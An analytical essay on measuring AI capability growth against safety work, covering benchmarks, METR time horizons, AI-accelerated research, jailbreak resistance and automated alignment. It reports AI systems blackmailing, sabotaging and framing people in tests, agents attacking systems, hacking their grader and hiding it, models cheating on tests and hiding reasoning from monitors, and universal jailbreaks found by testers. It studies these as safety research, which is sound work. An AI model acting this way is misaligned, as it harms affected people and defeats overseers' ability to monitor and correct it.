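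Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They couldn't rank these models by their loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. At that scale, loss is therefore least reliable for comparing models that differ in their data, which contributed most to progress. OpenAI's test text has a related weakness, since a model trained on more code in OpenAI's style might score better without being better at anything else. Other companies also can't use the text unless OpenAI shares it.

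### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit on capability.

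The main problem is that loss doesn't depend on RL, so it doesn't measure what RL adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL, so tracking only loss would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years.

Lorica also summarizes two ways Anthropic thinks a limit on pretraining could go wrong. Developers would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems (for example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them). They could also use the wait to find better ways to train models, so that capability would jump when they resumed. Both points seem right about a limit based on loss alone. They are weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which combines loss with other measurements, and neither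 is a reason to keep the figures secret.

### Test scores

The obvious alternative is to test finished models, which captures gains from every stage of training. But any single test soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The index treats the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all these numbers together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met.

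GPT-5 mini ranked fifth of 136 models on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and has since fallen to 91st of 242. It scores 146, while the best score listed on Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page is 173. Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months.

The index needs new tests to keep working. The same page lists top scores of 96% and 99% on two well-known tests of abstract reasoning, and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In the formula, if $\alpha_b = 1$, a model whose ability exceeds the test's difficulty by 3 units scores 95%. One more unit raises the score to 98%, and a second to 99%. Near the top, a few badly written questions can hide a real advance, and once two models both score 100%, the test can't show which is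 more capable.

How much acceleration an index shows also depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that progress sped up in three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration in the other three measures is specific to the kinds of task that developers train for.

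### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure has a more intuitive unit. Its researchers record or estimate how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. A simple form of the curve is

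$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model works for nearly five hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long, and it may need much less time itself.

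A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes this as the more useful number for deciding what to hand over without review. The 80% horizon can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when $\beta = 1$ but only 30 minutes when $\beta = 0.5$.

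METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. An update in January 2026 found much faster growth among newer models. *METR Time Horizons* puts their doubling time at about three and a half months, or growth of more than tenfold a year. If growth continued at that rate from Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 50 minutes, the horizon would reach about 52 hours a year later. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 39 hours.

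Those two numbers are extrapolations, and METR has trouble checking them for tasks that long. The January update raised the number of tasks that should take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still not many. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded from other evidence that the model was roughly on trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

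METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and it revealed a weakness that software tests tend to miss. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a rapidly rising time horizon in software may be weak evidence of better judgment. This is only partly reassuring, because a system with excellent software skills and poor judgment can still do a great deal of damage.

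### AI research by AI

If AI systems speed up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than past trends suggest. Anthropic therefore tracks how much of its research and development AI performs. IT之家 reported in 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of that work.

However, Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is larger if Claude also helps people with the work they lead, and smaller if much of Claude's share is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

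METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company for the assessment, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data.

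Most of the published evidence comes from a version of the ECI that Anthropic runs itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

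The case for a lasting acceleration depends a lot on a few unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. This seems like a reasonable compromise, and it would still be a large acceleration.

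METR's explanation of the acceleration is harder to check. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgment or reason from public data.

The public data also fit another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the pace of progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL a year later. METR partly agrees, and thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up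 in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress has stayed fast since then, and METR's reasons on that point are redacted.

### How much faster researchers must work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. She thinks methods are likely improving two to three times as fast as before. Better methods require both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder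 to find, so she suggests that AI may now be speeding up labor about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

Her most alarming point is that the effect may compound, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next twelve months. Still, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and the failures of judgment in its other tests suggest one reason the extrapolation might not hold.

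Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that these accounts leave out a likely response. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}R^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $R$ is the compute available for research. Suppose AI doubles $L$. If $R$ stays on its old path, progress becomes $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, times as fast. But researchers who can try twice as many ideas will want twice as much compute to test them. If the company provides it, progress doubles, with labor responsible for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

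METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli is talking about compute for experiments. He also cites Anthropic researchers who say ideas and compute hold them back, but writing code no longer does. His model assumes that extra compute costs the same however much a company uses, which he concedes is probably false. He calculates, though, that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown so fast that a large increase for research is at least believable.

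Tadepalli's objection also makes Cotra's numbers less extreme. If compute for experiments grew in step with labor, her simple model would require a two- to threefold increase in labor instead of a four- to ninefold one. The staff's twelvefold estimate would then be far too high, or would apply only to tasks such as coding.

I think the two percentages mostly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it useful, losing the AI would eventually remove both gains, so METR can reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. But someone deciding whether to restrict research compute needs to know what would happen if AI kept helping but the extra compute disappeared. Tadepalli's split is better for that purpose, and he argues that it supports such restrictions.

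Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

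### Choosing a gauge

Loss is most useful for following one developer's pretraining over time, with the same text and the same tokens. It can give early warning of a stronger model because it is available before the later stages of training begin, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as tests do when they become too easy. It is a poor choice for $C$ in the formula for required safety work, because the danger comes from what a finished system can do. If $C$ were based on loss, o3 would have needed no more safety work than GPT-4o.

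Capability indices are better for comparing finished models from different companies. But an index is an average, so a model that improved only at breaking into computers might score barely higher yet require much more safety work. Anyone deciding whether a particular system is safe to release needs tests of the specific abilities that could do harm. A score of 160 also doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80, so an exponent like $a$ has no clear meaning on that scale.

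Time horizons do multiply, so they are more convenient for thinking about the shortfall. Suppose the safety work required is proportional to the time horizon, so that $a = 1$. When horizons doubled every seven months, safety work had to grow 3.3-fold a year to keep up. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it has to grow nearly elevenfold a year. If $a = 0.5$, the required growth is 1.8-fold a year on the old trend and 3.3-fold on the new one. Nobody knows $a$, but under either assumption a safety program that kept pace with the old trend would quickly fall behind the new one.

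The acceleration of research is probably the most important quantity for judging how much time is left to prepare, though it's the hardest to measure. The other gauges describe existing models, and developers could see a shortfall coming sooner if they knew how fast the next ones would arrive. METR's assessment is the best attempt so far to measure it. It would be much more useful if evaluators repeated it every few months at several companies and outsiders could see more of the evidence.

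## What safety work achieves and whether it is enough

Compute, papers and grants show how much effort people put into safety. The results of that effort have no common unit, so they are harder to measure than the results of capability research.

A capability index can combine many tests because a model that does well on one hard exam usually does well on others. This is mostly not true of safety tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares how nine safety benchmarks rank the same models, and many of the rankings are barely related. Only the three tests of *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to break its own rules) clearly agree. The others cover problems such as social bias and flattery, and a model that avoids one doesn't necessarily avoid the other.

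An average would also hide the weakest category, which is the one attackers target. A model that withstands 99% of attacks in each of nine categories and 10% in a tenth withstands about 90% on average, but 90% of attacks in the tenth category succeed.

### When safety scores track capability

Some safety benchmarks may hardly measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the capability of 26 chat models with their scores on safety benchmarks. To measure capability, the researchers combined each model's scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number, using a standard statistical method that weights the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This number accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 scores, so it summarized capability fairly well. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each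 safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation).

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the math sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.8. Two popular alignment tests correlated with capability well above the 0.4 threshold. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, correlated at 0.79, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, correlated at 0.62. Both tests correlated about as strongly with training compute. A company could therefore improve its alignment score just by training a bigger model, and Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* to present such a gain as progress on safety.

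Ren and colleagues concluded that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are much like any other capability test, partly because capability tests correlate with each other at only 0.68 on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because a combined score that captures 71% of the variation in 12 tests has to correlate with a typical one of them at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). By that standard, MT-Bench looks like a capability test, but Chatbot Arena also measures something else.

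Safety improvements that come from greater capability still count. A model that understands instructions better makes fewer stupid mistakes, without extra work by anyone. But according to the paper, the same model can also do more damage if someone misuses it. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability will not measure this risk.

Later work supports the warning but complicates the method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says which were unsafe. Scores on R-Judge correlate with general knowledge at 0.71 if we average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 if we count just the safe ones. So whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on how we score it. The benchmark's official score is more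 seriously flawed, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

The choice of models also matters. Wang and colleagues found an apparent tradeoff between recognizing harmless records and refusing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64) with seven models, but it disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, which is better but still not many.

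A model can appear safe on a benchmark because it is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of them they complete. It also labeled 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge unsafe. AgentHarm gives the same score to a model that refuses a task and one that tries but gets stuck at the start. This may explain part of Llama's lead. If so, a more capable version that attempted the same tasks would complete more of them and score as less safe.

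Scores on benchmarks that test what a model is willing to do, or how well it resists attack, mostly don't correlate with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and the safety of their choices. One downside is that developers can't expect these kinds of safety to improve automatically as models become more capable.

### How long safeguards hold

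The British government's AI Security Institute has measured safeguards by how long skilled people need to break them. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works for many different malicious requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they have found one for every system they have tested. But finding one has become much harder in some cases. The testers compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known trick still worked. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, or about 40 times as much effort.

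This is probably the best evidence that safety work can produce large results quickly, but it covers only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. The Institute found other kinds of request much easier to get through, sometimes without any jailbreak, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available methods. Seven hours is also only a day's work for an expert. A novice would need far longer unless an expert published the method, which would then work only until the company fixed the hole.

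*AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) reports similar results from FAR.AI, the safety research nonprofit where Gleave works. Within a week or two, its testers found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o3 that succeeded every time. Gleave thinks the basic approach to safeguards works but companies have been sloppy in carrying it out. The Institute's data fit this view. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the Institute thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company put into it.

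Even excellent safeguards would only delay misuse. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the frontier, and a user can cheaply remove their safeguards. The Institute put the lag at four to eight months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) put it at three to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a frontier model gains a dangerous ability in January, perfect safeguards on that model keep the ability away from most criminals until some time between April and the following January. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can patch software or otherwise prepare. If a safeguard arrives eight months late, the buffer may already be over.

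### Whether good behavior carries over

Safeguards deal with people who want to misuse a model. Developers also need the model itself to behave well in situations they did not anticipate, and the evidence on this is more mixed.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure that earlier research had found in models across the industry. In fictional tests, a model works as an agent with a goal, and can advance the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. The researchers tried several cures:

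- They trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI turned down the unethical option. The rate only dropped to 15%.
- They used stories in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data to about 1%.
- They used conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of stories with a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the AI in these conversations takes no actions at all.

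The third cure is the most encouraging because its training looks so different from the test. It also did best on a broader check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

Training on imitations of the test reduced misbehavior on the test without improving behavior on the broader check, which made the test a less reliable measure. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. A near-perfect safety score can therefore mean either that the problem is gone or that the developers' training has kept the test from detecting it.

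Kutasov and colleagues also explain why the original failure happened. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. The models needed more safety work because they had gained a new kind of ability, not because the earlier work had been done badly. This is a small but unusually clear case of a jump in the amount of safety work required, which the smooth formula $R = kC^a$ would not have predicted.

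These experiments used models that were already old in May 2026, and Anthropic's later assessment is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because some methods generalize well on some tests but developers can't yet rely on them to do so. Part of the difficulty may be that the outcome depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

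Lindsey also says that old safety work can lose its value. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers has been one of the most useful ways to supervise it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is now working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If such changes made a fifth of existing safety work useless in a year, a field with 100 units of work would have to produce 20 new ones to replace what it lost, before meeting any new requirement.

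### Incidents and expert judgments

In 2026 the failures spread from fictional tests to real computer systems. AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and some tried to cover up what they had done. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the most serious case, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated targets and tried to hack the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

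Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues, soundly, that more capable agents with no worse intentions could have caused a catastrophe. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, though the timing is a guess.

The incidents are strong evidence that safety work was not sufficient by the companies' own standards, because developers did not want the incidents to happen and their safety work failed to prevent them. We can't infer much from the incidents about how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many times agents ran without trouble, and companies have started to look harder and publish more.

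Opinions had been more relaxed a year earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries have endorsed, was more critical of existing systems. According to Gleave's summary, it found considerable progress but no method that reliably prevents even plainly unacceptable behavior, such as an agent cheating on its tests.

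The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It concludes that capabilities, use and revenues are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. Many contributors work on safety and may be inclined to think it needs more attention, though others work for companies with the opposite interest. A difference in growth rates alone also doesn't establish a shortfall.

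It also claims, more surprisingly, that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, safety work falls short in both knowledge and practice. Suppose a set of systems needs 100 units of safety work, known methods would supply 70 if everyone used them, and companies apply only 50. The shortfall is 50 units, but 20 of those need no new research. Casper and Mindermann treat image-based sexual abuse as largely a problem of practice, because the science is fairly mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Methods for overseeing AI systems that do AI research are much less settled. Developers already use AI for much of that oversight, so people may struggle to check whether it works.

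### Coverage, lag and remaining risk

There are at least three ways to say how large a shortfall is.

*Coverage* is the share of the required safety work that people have done, or $S/R$. It is easy to understand, and the 50% in the last example makes the shortfall clear. But nobody can measure $R$ for a frontier system as a whole. A company can count how many items on a safety checklist it has completed, which is useful as long as nobody assumes the checklist covers everything the system needs.

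*Lag* is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of an adequate safeguard. Suppose safeguards run six months behind and capability doubles every four months. Capability then doubles one and a half times before the safeguards arrive, so the best models are $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8, times as capable as the best ones that the safeguards can handle. With a lag of $L$ months and a doubling time of $T$ months, the gap is

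$$\text{gap} = 2^{L/T}.$$

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The lag can therefore stay the same while the gap grows rapidly. Suppose the doubling time for capability falls from four months to two, while the capability level that safety researchers can handle still doubles every four months. Six months later, they have just caught up with the models that existed when the acceleration began. The lag is still six months, but capability has doubled three times, so the gap is eightfold even though safety work has not slowed. After another six months, the lag is nine months and the gap is almost 23-fold. To keep the gap at 2.8-fold, researchers would have had to cut the lag to three months.

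We can convert the gap into coverage if we assume a value for the exponent $a$. If $a = 1$, a gap of 2.8 means that safety work covers 35% of what the best models need, and a gap of 8 means 12.5%. If $a = 1.5$, the figures are 21% and about 4%.

The main advantage of lag as a measure is that it uses dates. Evaluators can record when a model first passes a test of some dangerous ability, and they can estimate the doubling time for at least some skills. In the Institute's tests, for example, the length of the cyberattack tasks that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. It is harder to decide when a safeguard is "adequate". Models first beat the Institute's biology experts on open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, and by the end of 2025 the Institute had tested a system whose biological safeguards withstood experts for seven hours. If seven hours is enough, the safeguard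 took less than two years to arrive. But if an adequate safeguard is one that experts can't break, it still hadn't arrived when the Institute published its results, so the lag was nearly two years and still growing.

*Remaining risk* is the chance of harm after all the safety work, multiplied by how bad the harm would be. This is what people ultimately care about, and it can rise even as coverage improves. Suppose the risk is proportional to the uncovered share times the damage a model could do. If coverage rises from 50% to 80% but more capable models can do ten times as much damage, the risk quadruples, from 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to 0.2 × 10 = 2.

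Developers can measure the remaining risk of frequent failures, such as the 22% rate in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, but not of rare disasters. If 100,000 independent test runs produce no disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A company whose agents do a million jobs a day could still have up to 30 disasters a day. The calculation also holds only if models behave the same way in tests as in real use, and Casper and Mindermann list models' ability to notice that they are being tested among the current obstacles to evaluating them. Estimates of both the probability and the size of catastrophic harm therefore still rest mostly on judgment.

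Remaining risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a system, but lag is probably the better one to publish, as long as it comes with a stated standard and a doubling time. For each dangerous ability, a company could give the date when one of its models first showed it and the date when a safeguard first survived, say, 100 hours of expert attack. This would give outsiders a common number to argue about, even if they disagreed about whether 100 hours is enough.

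## Whether the imbalance corrects itself

A surge in coal did not worry George, because he expected cheap coal to help every industry that burned it. Capability progress could help safety work in the same way. Safety researchers study AI models and use them as assistants, so better models may make their work more productive. If this effect is strong enough, the shortfall will shrink without anyone slowing capabilities work.

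### Better models as research subjects

AI companies have long defended their work on frontier models partly by arguing that it helps safety. In 2023 Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

Amodei uses a version of the argument to explain why he now wants to slow down, though in 2023 he thought the idea "made little sense." In his view, developers would not have known what to do with the extra time, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers now have a great deal to study in current models. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical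 levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

Published work allows a partial test of how much safety research needs the best models. One dataset contains 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. A language model compared each one with the best AI of its time and, for the 477 with enough evidence, scored how much the central result depended on frontier capability.

| Score | Meaning | Share |
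|---|---|---|
| 1 | The central result needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the central result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The central result needed a frontier model | 2.7% |

The median score is 2. To score a 4, a paper had to use a frontier model and show that a weaker one wouldn't be enough. Only 13 papers met that standard.

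Influential work depended more on capability. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, the median score was 3 and 7.3% scored 4. Frontier companies contributed to 36% of all papers but 52% of the highly cited ones. Better models may lead to better research, but people may also pay more attention to papers from famous companies.

Scores differ a lot between subfields. The median score was 3 for evaluations and benchmarks, 2 for interpretability and 1 for theory, where none of the 43 papers scored above 2. Research on control and monitoring had the largest share of papers scoring 4, at 8.9%. This makes sense because safeguards against a scheming model are hard to test if the only model available is too weak to scheme.

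The small share of 4s is probably more reliable than the boundary between 2 and 3. A person who checked ten papers by hand agreed with the language model on five and disagreed on the other five, always between a 2 and a 3. When the model rescored 100 papers with instructions that favored finding dependence on the frontier, it still gave only 5% a 4.

However, the scores compare each paper with a frontier that kept moving. The original research on models that blackmail people scored 3, partly because DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier by then, blackmailed someone in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Nobody had a model like DeepSeek-R1 in 2023. The low scores therefore show that researchers can do most safety work somewhat behind the frontier, but not that they could have done the same work if AI had stopped improving years ago.

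The trend over time fits this reading. Papers scoring 1 or 2 made up 88% of the total for 2019–2022 and 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots had arrived, and their share has hardly changed since. So capability progress opened up new safety research, but most safety research since then hasn't needed the newest models. This supports Amodei's claim that a slowdown would be useful now. It supports his view of 2023 less strongly, because researchers in theory and interpretability could have used the extra time then, even if nobody could yet have studied agents properly.

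### Better models as research assistants

Models can also do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, a small version of the problem of how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could.

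Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

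*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later, broader experiment in which teams of five Claude agents worked to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and shared what they learned. Their leading methods reduced all ten failures, even on tests the agents had never seen.

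The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

In their most interesting result, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of its successor, the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours raised the newer model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If every generation of models could do this for the next, a surge in capability would produce much of the safety work it required, as George would have hoped. But the audit covered only the ten failures, and nobody has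 shown that the method works for failures that have no test.

### Which side speeds up more

Coal mines burned coal in their own pumping engines, so cheap coal also helped people dig more coal. This loop is much more important for AI, because agents that help with safety research can also help build better agents.

Suppose AI makes capability progress $x$ times as fast and safety work $y$ times as fast. Without AI's help, capability would multiply by $g$ every year and safety work would just keep up, multiplying by $g^a$. With AI's help, the share of required safety work that people have done after $t$ years is

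$$\frac{S}{R} = g^{a(y-x)t}.$$

The share of needed safety work that gets done stays at 100% if AI helps both sides equally, and falls if it helps capability more. For example, suppose AI makes capability progress twice as fast ($g = 2$) and safety work one and a half times as fast ($a = 1.5$). Safety work then grows almost fivefold a year instead of less than threefold, but it covers only 59% of what is needed after one year and 35% after two.

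There are good reasons to expect AI to help capability research more than alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that capability researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model will do something terrible once people rely on it. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean. Chen and colleagues expect research to be slower for failures that may appear only when a model works for days. Their agents could try many ideas because each took half an hour.

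Automation will probably help different kinds of safety work at different times. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment means and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. He thinks present models are best suited to running experiments. Designing a good test is conceptual work, although experimenters now do it, and it is often the hardest part of their job.

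The difference is also partly a choice. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that companies concentrate on using AI to speed up capability research, for which they already have benchmarks. More benchmarks for safety research would help companies train models to do that research. This seems right for problems with a clear score, but somebody still has to decide which scores matter.

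### Mistakes that nobody notices

Automated safety research could also make the shortfall harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues worry about unintentional mistakes by AI agents as well as sabotage. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining ones tend to be those reviewers miss. AI mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

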